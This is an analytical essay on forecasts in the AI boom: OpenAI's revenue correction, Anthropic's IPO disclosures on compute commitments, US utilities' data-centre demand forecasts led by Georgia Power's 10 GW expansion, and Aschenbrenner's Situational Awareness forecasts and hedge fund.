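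Most accounts attribute the gap to an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon in full, while OpenAI leaves them out. They differ on who produced the higher number. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself had indicated almost $70 billion at an investor event. According to the *Financial Times* report summarised by Singh in *OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously signaled, FT reports*, OpenAI's investors had calculated it. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that they might have taken an estimate of $40 billion for August and increased it by 70%, the revenue growth OpenAI had reported to them.

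If that account is right, nobody had to lie to produce the higher figure. But OpenAI was negotiating a funding round at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and the figure was not corrected for about two weeks. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell after the correction, so investors evidently saw OpenAI's revenue as a guide to its suppliers' future sales.

Around the same time, OpenAI told investors it projected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026), which would have required 40% growth in three months. Annualised revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter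 blamed the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

One of these people said the November figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The report doesn't make clear whether that outlook was for November or the end of December. If it was for the end of December, OpenAI's internal figure was about $8 billion lower than the $70 billion it gave investors, which would be evidence of strategic misrepresentation. If it was for November, OpenAI told investors what it believed, since steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December passes through $62.6 billion at the end of November.

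OpenAI replied that it was still in the very early stages of realising the technology's economic potential. It pointed to its advertising business, which had reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, and to more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. The cash is good evidence against a crisis within months, but weaker evidence that OpenAI can fund its longer-term plan, because it has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

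Two flat months aren't strong evidence against the 2030 projection either. Growth of 77% a year is about 5% a month, so OpenAI ended November only about 9% below that path. The projection that failed, for the end of 2026, needed growth of about 12% a month. Some investors had already become more cautious by then. OpenAI had cut the round from $30 billion to about $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

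### What Anthropic had to tell its shareholders

Nvidia described its plan to invest in OpenAI more cautiously in a securities filing than in the public announcement. The September 2025 announcement said that Nvidia "intends" to invest "up to" $100 billion, and most headlines treated this as a finished deal. In the filing that November, Nvidia warned that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement. It also left the plan out of its guidance on future bookings.

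A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time faces stricter rules. Investors can sue it over a false or misleading statement in its prospectus without proving it meant to deceive them. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by companies that are already listed, but not those made in initial public offerings. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and sold its shares in November, so its figures can be compared with those OpenAI gave private investors.

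The clearest difference is in the compute commitments. Anthropic eventually disclosed the period and type of its obligations, which had been so hard to establish for OpenAI's $1.4 trillion. It left the total blank at first, and outsiders' estimates were hard to compare. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) contrasts a total of $518 billion over a decade, from a leaked draft, with a later estimate of up to $807 billion that mixed firm and conditional commitments. Anthropic then disclosed the total, which by 10 November was $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest spread out as far as 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

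The prospectus also names the main suppliers and what Anthropic owes them however much it uses, including at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through 2036. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the prospectus warns of conflicts of interest, because some of these suppliers are also investors, customers and competitors. OpenAI's private investors may have seen similar details, but the public hasn't.

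Anthropic wrote that it did not expect revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had said on a podcast early in 2026 that a company that bought capacity for tenfold annual growth would go bankrupt if that growth came a year late or was only fivefold.

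Anthropic's IPO prospectus was optimistic despite the legal liability attached to it. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, it effectively put the company's market opportunity at $40 trillion by estimating the value of all the work that knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025. Because this figure measures work already done, it can't turn out wrong in the way a sales forecast can, and it doesn't indicate how much of the $40 trillion Anthropic will earn.

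The forecast that mattered most for the share price became public through the press. In August, CNA's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, and that bankers and investors were using such forecasts to value the company. Nine months earlier, Anthropic's most optimistic figure for 2028 had been $70 billion. Legal liability may therefore have led Anthropic to keep the forecast out of public view, but not to make it more cautious.

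The warnings have a similar weakness. More than 90 pages of risk factors give Anthropic a defence if something goes wrong, so it has good reason to list every danger but little reason to rank them. One warning, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), is that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate", but it doesn't state what Anthropic anticipates. Scenario exercises often omit probabilities too, but they at least have to trace the consequences of a bad outcome.

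Even a simple set of scenarios adds something the warnings lack. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the quarter to September 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The table compares the $70.7 billion due over the following year with the revenue Anthropic would have at three growth rates.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, year to September 2027 | Payments due as a share of revenue |
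| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | $187 billion | 38% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 81% |
| None | $68 billion | 104% |

Liability is better than scenarios at establishing what a company has promised to pay, while scenarios are better at showing what happens if the hoped-for growth doesn't arrive. The $70.7 billion in this calculation is known only because Anthropic had to disclose it. With no growth, the payments would exceed all of Anthropic's revenue before it had paid its staff or sales partners. Anthropic could cover the gap for a while, since it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and the share sale raised $81 billion. But the payments will grow, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the five largest contracts alone will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered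 the capacity.

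## Electricity demand forecasts by US utilities

US utilities are planning power stations to supply the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay for. In states such as Georgia, a utility has a monopoly in its area and needs a state regulator's permission to build. To get permission, the utility has to show that customers will need the power, and its main evidence is its own demand forecast.

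### How a utility profits from building

The regulator lets a utility charge enough to recover its costs and earn a set return on the money its shareholders have invested. Suppose a utility builds $10 billion of new plant, borrows half the money and raises the rest from shareholders, and the regulator allows a 10% return on the shareholders' money. The plant then earns $500 million a year in profit at first, and less as it depreciates. The shareholders' real gain is smaller, because they could have invested the $5 billion elsewhere. If they would have accepted an 8% return, the plant is initially worth an extra $100 million a year to them.

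A utility earns far less by buying power from another company than by building its own plants. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* (2025) allows Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, to collect an extra $2.65 a year for each kilowatt it buys under new contracts, or $2.65 million a year for 1,000 megawatts (MW). If Georgia Power built 1,000 MW at the average cost of its latest plants, about $2.3 billion, it would earn about $115 million a year, assuming the same 50% equity and 10% return.

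Customers may have to pay for a plant even if the expected demand never comes. In Georgia, once the regulator has certified a plant as necessary, it generally can't stop the utility from recovering the approved cost from customers just because the forecast was wrong. The regulator's staff explained this in testimony in November 2025 (Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*). The regulator can still refuse costs that result from incompetence or fraud.

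A utility also has a legitimate reason to forecast high, because it must supply reliable power and gets the blame for blackouts. Both this and the profit motive encourage high forecasts, so one can't tell from a high forecast alone which of them is responsible.

### From connection requests to a forecast

A company that wants to build a data centre asks the local utility for a connection and states how much power it will eventually need. Developers often ask several utilities about the same project and build wherever they can get power first, as the economist Severin Borenstein explained in a talk reported by Broadband Breakfast. Asking costs developers little, and each utility sees only the requests it receives.

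In August 2026 Texas had more than 1,800 requests to connect to the grid, which together sought over five times the grid's peak demand. The peak, set in 2023, was about 85 GW, so the requests came to more than 400 GW, about twice the AI capacity that McKinsey's fastest scenario adds worldwide from 2025 to 2030. Borenstein said that utilities and regulators know such queues are inflated, but that people in the public debate treat them as a preview of demand. Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted data centres, has paused new projects pending a review.

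A careful utility therefore discounts the requests. Georgia Power forecasts ordinary demand from past trends and adds a separate estimate for very large customers, including data centres above 115 MW. For each large project, it estimates the probability that the developer will choose Georgia, that the developer will sign with Georgia Power, and that the project will start operating. The utility also allows for delays and for customers that use less power than they announced.

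Suppose a developer announces a 1,000 MW data centre. If the developer is certain to choose Georgia, has a 60% chance of signing and then a 90% chance of opening the centre, and would use 80% of the announced power, the project adds 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 432 MW to the forecast on average. If the developer has only a 50% chance of choosing Georgia, the project adds 216 MW.

Georgia Power used 100% both for developers that owned their site and for those that held only an option to buy one. It used 50% for developers with no site. Trokey and colleagues proposed 50% for an option and 25% for no site, which would halve the contribution of each project in those two groups. An option is a weak sign of commitment because a developer can hold options in several states. If a developer held options in three states for one data centre, and all three utilities followed Georgia Power's rule, each would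 assume that the developer was certain to choose its state, though only one would get the data centre.

National forecasts have risen quickly as these requests have come in. *Hard numbers and projections of data center impacts on power loads*, by the consultancy Grid Strategies, adds up the five-year forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with the federal regulator. The expected growth in the country's summer peak rose from 24 GW in the 2022 forecasts to 166 GW in the 2025 forecasts. Grid Strategies compared the data-centre part with market analysts' reports and judged it about 25 GW too high.

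### Georgia Power's 10 GW expansion

In its January 2022 long-term plan, Georgia Power identified no significant growth in demand from data centres. By October 2023 it was asking for more capacity to serve them, and in July 2025 it applied to add 9,885 MW, mostly gas plants and batteries. It expected its summer peak to rise from 17,288 MW in 2025 to 26,979 MW in 2031, or 7.7% a year. According to Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion*, construction would cost about $16.5 billion, and customers could pay $50 billion to $60 billion over several decades.

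Trokey and colleagues compared four of the company's forecasts of large-customer demand in 2025 with the demand that had appeared by 31 July.

| Forecast filed | Overestimate of large-customer demand in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 454% |
| January 2025 | 126% |
| February 2025 | 84% |
| September 2025 | 16% |

Data centres that opened later in the year would narrow these gaps, and the sample included only four operating data centres. The errors were also small compared with the whole system. Georgia Power's 2023 forecast of its total peak in 2025 was about 95 MW higher than its September 2025 forecast. But large customers account for most of the growth expected by 2031, so the same percentage error would matter much more by then.

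Thirty-three of the 135 data-centre projects that had entered Georgia Power's pipeline had left it. Developers had cancelled or indefinitely delayed 20 of the 33. Most of the other 13 left because the company made no offer or because they had shrunk below the size limit.

Only about 1,900 MW of the request was covered by contracts under new rules requiring minimum payments from large customers. Georgia Power replied that if demand fell short, it could sign other customers, delay construction or change its later targets, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise* (2025). Trokey and colleagues answered that each of these would cost money too. The staff recommended approving only about a third of the new supply at first, and warned that the full expansion could eventually add $20 or more to monthly household bills, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's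 *Georgia Power PSC staff strike deal to allow historic data center expansion* (2025).

The staff and Georgia Power settled on 10 December 2025, and nine days later the commissioners unanimously approved the settlement, with all 9,885 MW included. In return, Georgia Power must use revenue from large customers to hold down a typical household's bill by at least $8.50 a month from 2029 to 2031, even if the expected customers don't arrive. It also can't ask for more money for an over-budget plant until six months before it is due to open.

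The guarantee puts some of the cost of a bad forecast on the company that made it, but only for three years. The new gas turbines should last about 45 years, according to Mother Jones' *These Utilities May Be Wildly Overestimating the AI Boom*. If data centres left Georgia in 2035, the guarantee would have expired.

### How Greenlink calculated a 0.2% chance

In March 2026 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes expanding gas power in the region, promoted a study it had commissioned on utilities in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas. The study estimated about a 0.2% chance that the utilities' plans would match actual demand growth. Researchers from Greenlink Analytics, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, and Science for Georgia, which campaigns for the use of science in public policy, wrote the study.

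*Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, by Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues, estimates that the region's data centres had a capacity of 4.3 GW in 2025 and that utilities expected at least 10 GW more by 2031, for a total of at least 14.3 GW. The team collected 15 growth rates from published forecasts of the US and world markets. These ranged from 7% to 27% a year until 2030, with slower growth afterwards in nearly all of them. Each of 100,000 simulations used one randomly chosen rate for the earlier years and another for the later ones. Capacity exceeded 14.3 GW by 2031 in 218 simulations, or 0.22%. That number fell to 13 when the team added optimistic assumptions about more efficient chips, cooling and software.

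The 0.22% is the share of random combinations of published forecasts that reached the utilities' figure. It equals the probability of that much demand only if the 15 forecasts cover the real possibilities in the right proportions. They may not, because forecasters often rely on the same data and can all be wrong in the same direction, as the bank analysts were about AI investment.

The study also assumes that data centres in the Southeast grow at the national or global rate. A single region can grow much faster if developers move there. Swartz (2026) reports in *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* that Georgia now leads all states in data-centre construction.

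The required growth rate also depends on the starting level. The study used 4.3 GW, although utility filings suggested 5.1 to 6.7 GW. Adding 10 GW by 2031 requires growth of 22% a year from 4.3 GW, but only 16% from 6.7 GW.

The result also depends heavily on when growth slows down. The study describes the faster rates as lasting until 2030, but in its published results they last only until 2029. At the 97.5th percentile, for example, capacity grows by 27% a year to 11.2 GW in 2029 and then by only 6% in 2030. Another year of 27% growth would have brought capacity to 14.2 GW in 2030, and even the slowest of the later rates would then have taken it past 14.3 GW in 2031. The 27% rate is one of 15, so if each was equally likely, about 7% of the simulations would have exceeded the utilities' figure, roughly 30 times as many as the study reported.

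A 7% chance would still put the utilities' forecast near the top of the range, so the study's general warning still holds, but its central estimate looks low. In the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Experts say utilities’ projected data center growth is speculative* (2026), Amy Sharma of Science for Georgia puts the most likely need at 3.5 to 5.5 GW for all four states. Even the most cautious forecast by the Georgia regulator's staff, which counted large customers only if they had signed contracts, had Georgia Power's peak growing by about 5.2 GW by 2031. That figure includes growth from homes and ordinary businesses, but it covers only one utility.

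The critics have interests too. A lower demand forecast weakens the case for new gas plants and pipelines, which the law centre and Greenlink would like to avoid. In the article that Mother Jones republished from the news site Grist, Sharma said that people would be much less upset about the 10 GW if it were "sustainable, smart growth", which suggests that some of the opposition is to gas and not to the forecast. But people with different politics also doubt the forecasts. *Data Centers: Counting Gigawatts Before They Hatch*, a post on Energy Bad Boys, an energy newsletter whose writers have spent years criticising net-zero policies, also says that utilities have reasons to overestimate demand.

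### Contracts and demand since the approval

Georgia Power's best answer to its critics has been to sign customers. By April 2026, 32 large customers had committed to about 15.6 GW, and 21 of their projects were under construction, according to Georgia Power (2026). In July its parent, Southern Company, told investors that customers had already claimed all the capacity the regulator approved in December (Swartz, 2026, *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up*). By November Southern had contracts for 21 GW across its utilities in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi, and construction had begun on more than 16 GW of that (Zacks Equity Research, 2026, *SO Q3 Earnings Beat on Data Center Demand, Outlook Raised*).

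These contracts are much stronger evidence than connection requests, but customers may use less power than they contracted for. Trokey and colleagues found that Georgia Power let customers of 100 MW or more reduce their peak demand once after signing.

Actual use is also growing quickly. Southern's data-centre customers used 59% more electricity in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The path that Manickaraj and colleagues attributed to the region's utilities required 35% growth in 2026. The comparison is rough because Southern reports electricity use, whereas the study measured capacity, and Southern's territory covers only part of the region. Even so, growth this fast is hard to reconcile with a 0.2% chance of that path.

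Southern's total retail sales grew only 3.5% after adjusting for the weather, because data centres are still a small part of the system. Georgia Power forecast in 2025 that its peak demand would rise by 9% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, so those years will test the forecast much more severely than 2026 has.

Older forecasts give some support to both sides. In the 1970s and 1980s, US utilities expected demand to grow about 7% a year, but it grew 3% to 4%. Over ten years, 7% growth nearly doubles demand, while 3.5% raises it by 41%. Utilities abandoned many half-built coal and nuclear plants, and customers paid for part of the losses. Warnings in the late 1990s that the internet would soon use half of US electricity were also wrong. Manickaraj and colleagues found that Georgia Power consistently overestimated peak demand from 2007 to 2016, but that its forecasts from 2017 to 2023 were much closer.

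Utilities have also failed to forecast growth, as Georgia Power did in January 2022. Expected growth in Dominion Energy's Virginia territory, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, rose from 2.2% a year in the 2022 forecast to 6.3% in the 2025 forecast. The later forecast could be too high, but anyone who had planned for 2.2% would have had little time to catch up.

### The cost of building too little

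In PJM, the wholesale electricity market that covers much of the mid-Atlantic region, demand has already risen faster than supply. Borenstein estimated that this had added 2 to 3 cents, or 10% to 20%, to the retail price of a kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $20 to $30 more, at least as much as the Georgia staff feared from overbuilding. PJM buys some of its capacity years in advance based on demand forecasts, so inflated forecasts may account for part of the increase.

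In *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia* (2026), Kim Greene, then Georgia Power's chief executive, defended the company's approach by pointing to other states' difficulties and arguing that planning ahead had kept supply reliable and bills stable. Georgia Power (2026) has since raised its estimate of a typical household's annual saving, starting in 2029, from $102 to $180. That saving depends on revenue from the same large customers whose demand is in dispute. Greene's argument has some merit, because a large new customer can help pay for the existing grid. But although a shortage raises prices at once, customers may pay for an unnecessary gas plant for decades.

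Flexible demand can reduce both risks. OpenAI's contract for a 3,200 MW site near Savannah lets Georgia Power cut up to 1,000 MW at times of high demand. According to a Duke University study that Trokey and colleagues cite, Southern's system could take on 6,400 MW of new demand if those customers gave up 0.25% of their electricity, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. As far as the staff could tell, Georgia Power had not included this possibility in its 2025 forecast.

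### Ways to correct the forecasts

The simplest correction is to discount the pipeline by the share of past projects that failed. The consultancy London Economics International did this in testimony on Georgia Power's forecast. It reduced expected demand from large customers by 25% in the near term and by 37% from 2028, when developers would have more time to go elsewhere.

The failure rate is difficult to choose. One of Georgia Power's quarterly reports implied a rate of 51%, but that figure included projects at an early stage of review. Trokey and colleagues' figure for data centres was 24%. A pipeline of 10,000 MW would shrink to 4,900 MW at the higher rate and to 7,600 MW at the lower one. London Economics also applied its discount to a forecast that Georgia Power had already adjusted for risk, so it may have counted some cancellations twice. Past failure rates become less useful when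 the rules change, since a utility that starts demanding deposits will lose its least serious applicants.

The Georgia staff also offered the regulator a choice of demand scenarios.

| Forecast | Growth in summer peak, 2025–2031 |
| --- | --- |
| Georgia Power's forecast | 9,691 MW |
| Staff's corrected version of the company's model | 6,949 MW |
| Only large customers with signed contracts | 5,185 MW |

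These scenarios were useful because each changed specific assumptions, so the regulator could see how much new plant depended on them. It could have approved enough for the lowest scenario and waited for more contracts before approving the rest. Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg of the clean-energy institute RMI argue more generally in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* that planning for the whole system can lower costs and keep options open. But scenarios don't bind anyone, and the commissioners approved the full request after seeing all three. The financial guarantee settled the dispute with the staff, not the choice of scenario.

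The supply of AI chips is another check on the forecasts for many utilities, because a data centre without chips uses very little power. By this test, most of the Texas queue can't be real, but the result for Southern is less clear. Southern's 21 GW of contracts equals 70% of Epoch AI's 30 GW estimate for all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. If all 21 GW is for AI and will be in use by the end of 2030, Southern's customers would need about a third of the capacity added worldwide if world capacity grows by a factor of 1.25 a year, or about 7% if it grows by a factor of 1.6. Whether the contracts are plausible therefore depends on a forecast of chip sales, and the companies that sell the chips are best informed to make one.

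Long contracts make customers pay if they overestimate their own demand. The utility AEP Ohio had 30 GW of requests from data centres, enough to more than triple its peak demand. The state regulator then approved a rule that data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they don't use it. Requests fell to 13 GW, according to Energy Bad Boys. Ohio's regulators have also approved a settlement that requires large customers to make a 12-year commitment before a utility invests in new substations or transmission lines for them, and Google was the first to accept.

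Such a rule removes duplicate requests by making developers pay for them. Suppose a developer wants one 1,000 MW data centre and has requested power in three states. If requests are free, it has no reason to withdraw two of them, but if it had to sign an 85% contract in each state, it would pay for 1,700 MW at sites it never meant to build. The rule also discourages oversized requests for a single site, since a developer that expects to use 500 MW would no longer ask for 1,000 MW just to be safe. The utility and the regulator do not have to guess which requests are genuine, because the developer, who knows its own plans best, loses money by exaggerating them.

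Long contracts put small developers at a disadvantage, because they find it harder than Google to commit for 12 years, even when their projects are sound. The contracts can also end long before the plants are due to retire. New large customers in Georgia can commit to 15 years, a third of the 45 years a gas turbine is expected to last. If a customer leaves then and the utility has spread the plant's cost evenly over 45 years, two-thirds of that cost is still unpaid. Unless someone else uses the power, the remaining customers may have to pay the rest.

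A contract also can't stop an AI company that overestimates its own sales from signing up for too much power in good faith, and its protection lasts only as long as the company can pay. Southern's newer contracts therefore require collateral, but most of the contracts that Georgia Power had signed by late 2025 predated the new rules and had weaker protections. OpenAI's site near Savannah alone could draw 3.2 GW, compared with the 1.9 GW that all of OpenAI used in 2025, so Georgia's electricity customers now have a stake in whether OpenAI meets its revenue projections.

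## Two forecasts by investors, Situational Awareness and the Citrini memo

When a utility or a chipmaker forecasts too much demand, other people often pay for part of the mistake. Investors who bet on their own forecasts can lose their own money, which might make them more careful. Two widely read accounts of AI's future came from investors or people who advise them. *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted a vast industrial build-out, and he started a hedge fund of the same name to bet on it. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by Citrini Research, a firm that sells investment research, imagines an economic collapse caused by AI. Shares in several of the companies it named fell sharply the day after it appeared.

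### The argument over money at stake

An investor who bets on a boom can lose everything if the forecast is wrong, whereas an analyst who only publishes the forecast loses little. A large position is therefore good evidence that the investor believes the forecast. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, told NDTV Profit that in finance an idea has "kind of a scoreboard".

But someone who already owns an asset gains when other people come to think it is worth more, whether or not they are right. In a 2020 case about the company BofI, a US federal appeals court discounted blog posts by a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls. Lawyers writing in Fortune (2025) explain that the court did so because the short seller had a financial interest in convincing others to sell. Another short seller, Andrew Left, went on trial for market manipulation in May 2026. Levine (2026), in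 *Sometimes Andrew Left Was Right*, summarises the prosecutors' theory that Left bet against a share and told his followers that the company was a fraud, and that they then sold.

Researchers disagree about how common such manipulation is. Joshua Mitts concluded in a 2020 paper that it was widespread among short sellers who publish under pseudonyms. Block, who is a short seller and so has an interest in the answer, replied in *Distorting the Shorts* (2022) that Mitts's own data showed investors mostly regarded these short sellers' articles as correct.

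Both arguments can be right, because a stake encourages honesty only if the investor will still hold it when the forecast can be checked. Suppose an investor owns a share priced at $100, believes it is worth $100, and publishes a forecast that implies it is worth $150. Readers push the price up to $120. The investor makes $20 from the exaggeration by selling that week, but makes nothing if they have to wait until the truth comes out and the price returns to $100.

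Even then, it encourages sincerity but not necessarily accuracy. The football fans in Massey and colleagues' study stayed over-optimistic for a whole season despite rewards for accuracy, and an investor with a large position has a strong reason to want the forecast to come true.

### The 2024 essay's numbers

Aschenbrenner had an interest from the start and was open about it. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released the same day as the essay, Patel introduced him as the founder of a new investment firm and named its backers.

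He forecast by extending trends. The computing power behind the largest AI training runs had been growing about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. In the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he projected that the largest training clusters would keep growing at that rate and guessed that total AI investment would grow more slowly, doubling every year.

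| Quantity | Aschenbrenner's number | What is known in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World AI investment in 2026 | About $500 billion | About $755 billion from five cloud companies, some of it not for AI |
| Power for AI worldwide in 2026, compared with US electricity production | 5% | About 6%, if the chips installed by the end of 2025 ran at full power all year |
| Largest training cluster in 2026 | About 1 GW | Unclear; OpenAI used 1.9 GW in total in 2025 |
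| AI revenue | $100 billion a year at one big technology company by mid-2026 | Annualised revenue of $81 billion at Anthropic and about $50 billion at OpenAI |
| AGI | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 | Not yet due |

The essay's investment forecast was too low, but much more accurate than bank analysts' forecasts. In January 2025, seven months after the essay, the analysts still expected the five cloud companies to spend $300 billion in 2026. Aschenbrenner pointed out that his numbers were close to AMD's forecast of a $400 billion chip market in 2027, but this was weak support because AMD sells the chips.

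The power figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW at the end of 2025. Running 30 GW continuously for a year would use 263 TWh, and the United States produces about 4,250 TWh a year. Real use is lower, but the industry added a lot of capacity during 2026, so 5% looks about right. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach also credits him with seeing early that power would limit the build-out more than chips would. Waiting times for large gas turbines have since reached six years.

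Aschenbrenner forecast revenue by extending OpenAI's growth, a method he admitted was naive. OpenAI's annualised revenue had doubled in the six months to February 2024, to $2 billion. If it had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached $72 billion by September 2026. It reached about $50 billion, which is one doubling every 6.7 months. When he wrote of $100 billion in revenue, he was thinking of companies like Google and Microsoft, but the company known to have come close was Anthropic, then a small start-up.

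The AGI forecast is the hardest to score. Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that AI would soon master a difficult science benchmark, on which one model scored 94.3% in 2026. But no science test can establish that AI can do most economically valuable work, which is what AGI means. The forecast's wording, "strikingly plausible", also doesn't give a probability. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that he never said it was likely, although many readers took him to mean that.

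His numbers for 2030 are far more extreme than those for 2026. He projected $8 trillion of investment that year, twice the top of Nvidia's range, and AI using as much electricity as the United States now produces. That would be about 485 GW on average, and reaching it from 30 GW would take growth of about 1.75 times a year for five years. His forecasts have scored well so far, but only for the early years, when a moderately wrong growth rate makes little difference.

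### What the fund's returns measure

Aschenbrenner raised about $100 million and turned it into roughly $40 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. His fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter, but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* shows how, with $100 growing to $539 and then falling to $189.

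Almost all of the loss came in July, and it had more to do with how the fund was built than with what its founder had forecast. Mint reports that for each $100 of capital, the fund held $160 of shares and had bet against another $100 of shares. If its holdings fell by 35% and the shares it bet against rose by 10%, it would lose $56 on the first and $10 on the second, leaving $34. Someone who had just put $100 into the same holdings would have $65.

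The fund would then be much more fragile. It would hold $104 of shares on $34 of capital, so another 10% fall would cost it almost a third of its remaining capital. At that point lenders demand more collateral, and a fund that can't provide it has to sell, however sure it is that prices will recover. Aschenbrenner's fund sold about $16 billion of shares in a single trade at the end of July. He wrote to investors that the month should have been "a 50%+ drawdown", so he thought even a better-built fund would have lost at least half its value.

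Other investors owned many of the same shares as the fund. The analytics firm S3 Partners blamed the fund's losses on concentrated, leveraged positions in crowded trades and found no sign of a coordinated attack by short sellers, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack*. In Financial Express' *Very expensive scars*, Aschenbrenner says shares associated with the fund came under extra selling pressure, in a process "essentially similar to a bank run". His fame, which had helped him attract money, probably added to that pressure.

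Meanwhile, the build-out he had forecast continued. Nvidia's data-centre sales were about a fifth higher in the quarter to October than in the quarter to July. Share prices depend on how results compare with what investors already expected, so a forecast can come true while the shares fall. According to Hindustan Times, for example, Anthropic's shares fell after one of the company's researchers used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

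One part of the loss is relevant to his thesis. The fund had bet against software and outsourcing companies because it expected AI to take their business, and some of their shares rose by as much as 50%. But one bad month can't show whether AI will replace these companies over several years. The 439% gain is also weak evidence, because borrowing magnified both the gain and the loss.

### A trillion dollars by the end of 2027

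In November 2026 Aschenbrenner made an even bolder forecast in a 167-page letter to his investors. He expected the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Some coverage, including Mint's, presented this as revenue earned during 2027, which would be a much stronger claim. If their combined annualised revenue grew steadily from its recent level of about $131 billion to $1 trillion in December 2027, the two companies would earn only about $470 billion during that year.

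For Anthropic alone, he gave $1.2 trillion if it grew with few constraints and $420 billion if AI was heavily restricted. Analysts expect it to earn $132 billion in 2027 and $248 billion in 2028, according to *Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie* on the German finance site finanzen.net. If growth is steady, those totals imply an annual rate of about $180 billion at the end of 2027. The table starts from $81 billion in October 2026.

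| Path | Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Growth per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implied by analysts' estimates | About $180 billion | 6% |
| Aschenbrenner, with heavy restrictions | $420 billion | 12% |
| Growth of the third quarter of 2026 continues | About $490 billion | 14% |
| Aschenbrenner, with few constraints | $1.2 trillion | 21% |

To reach his cautious figure, Anthropic would therefore have to keep growing for another 14 months almost as fast as it did in the third quarter of 2026. That is possible, since Anthropic has beaten its own projections before. Growth would have to speed up considerably to reach the higher figure.

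Aschenbrenner describes two ways for AI to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue. In one, AI takes about 3% of the world's white-collar wages. In the other, 50,000 people each use $20 million of AI a year, which is his estimate for a typical Anthropic researcher. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a hostile review that quotes the letter at length, objects that Anthropic's own use of Claude is a cost and brings in no revenue. Aschenbrenner's fund is a better guide to what customers will pay. Its 28 employees together spend about $20 million a year on AI, or $0.7 million each. At that rate, the labs would need 1.4 million paying users to reach $1 trillion.

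Nearly all of his wealth is in the fund, and Anthropic makes up about half of the fund's remaining $10 billion. He is also married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. The letter disclosed the marriage and said that the couple never discuss confidential company information and that the fund's trades in Anthropic now need approval in advance.

He therefore probably believes his own forecast. He published his views before he had a fund to protect, and he would lose a lot of money if he were badly wrong. Desirability bias and selection are harder to rule out. Many investors made bold bets on AI in 2024, and people now read 167 pages from the one who made 439% in six months. Fortune (2025) reported that some people already saw him as a rare genius and others, including former colleagues, as a lucky novice.

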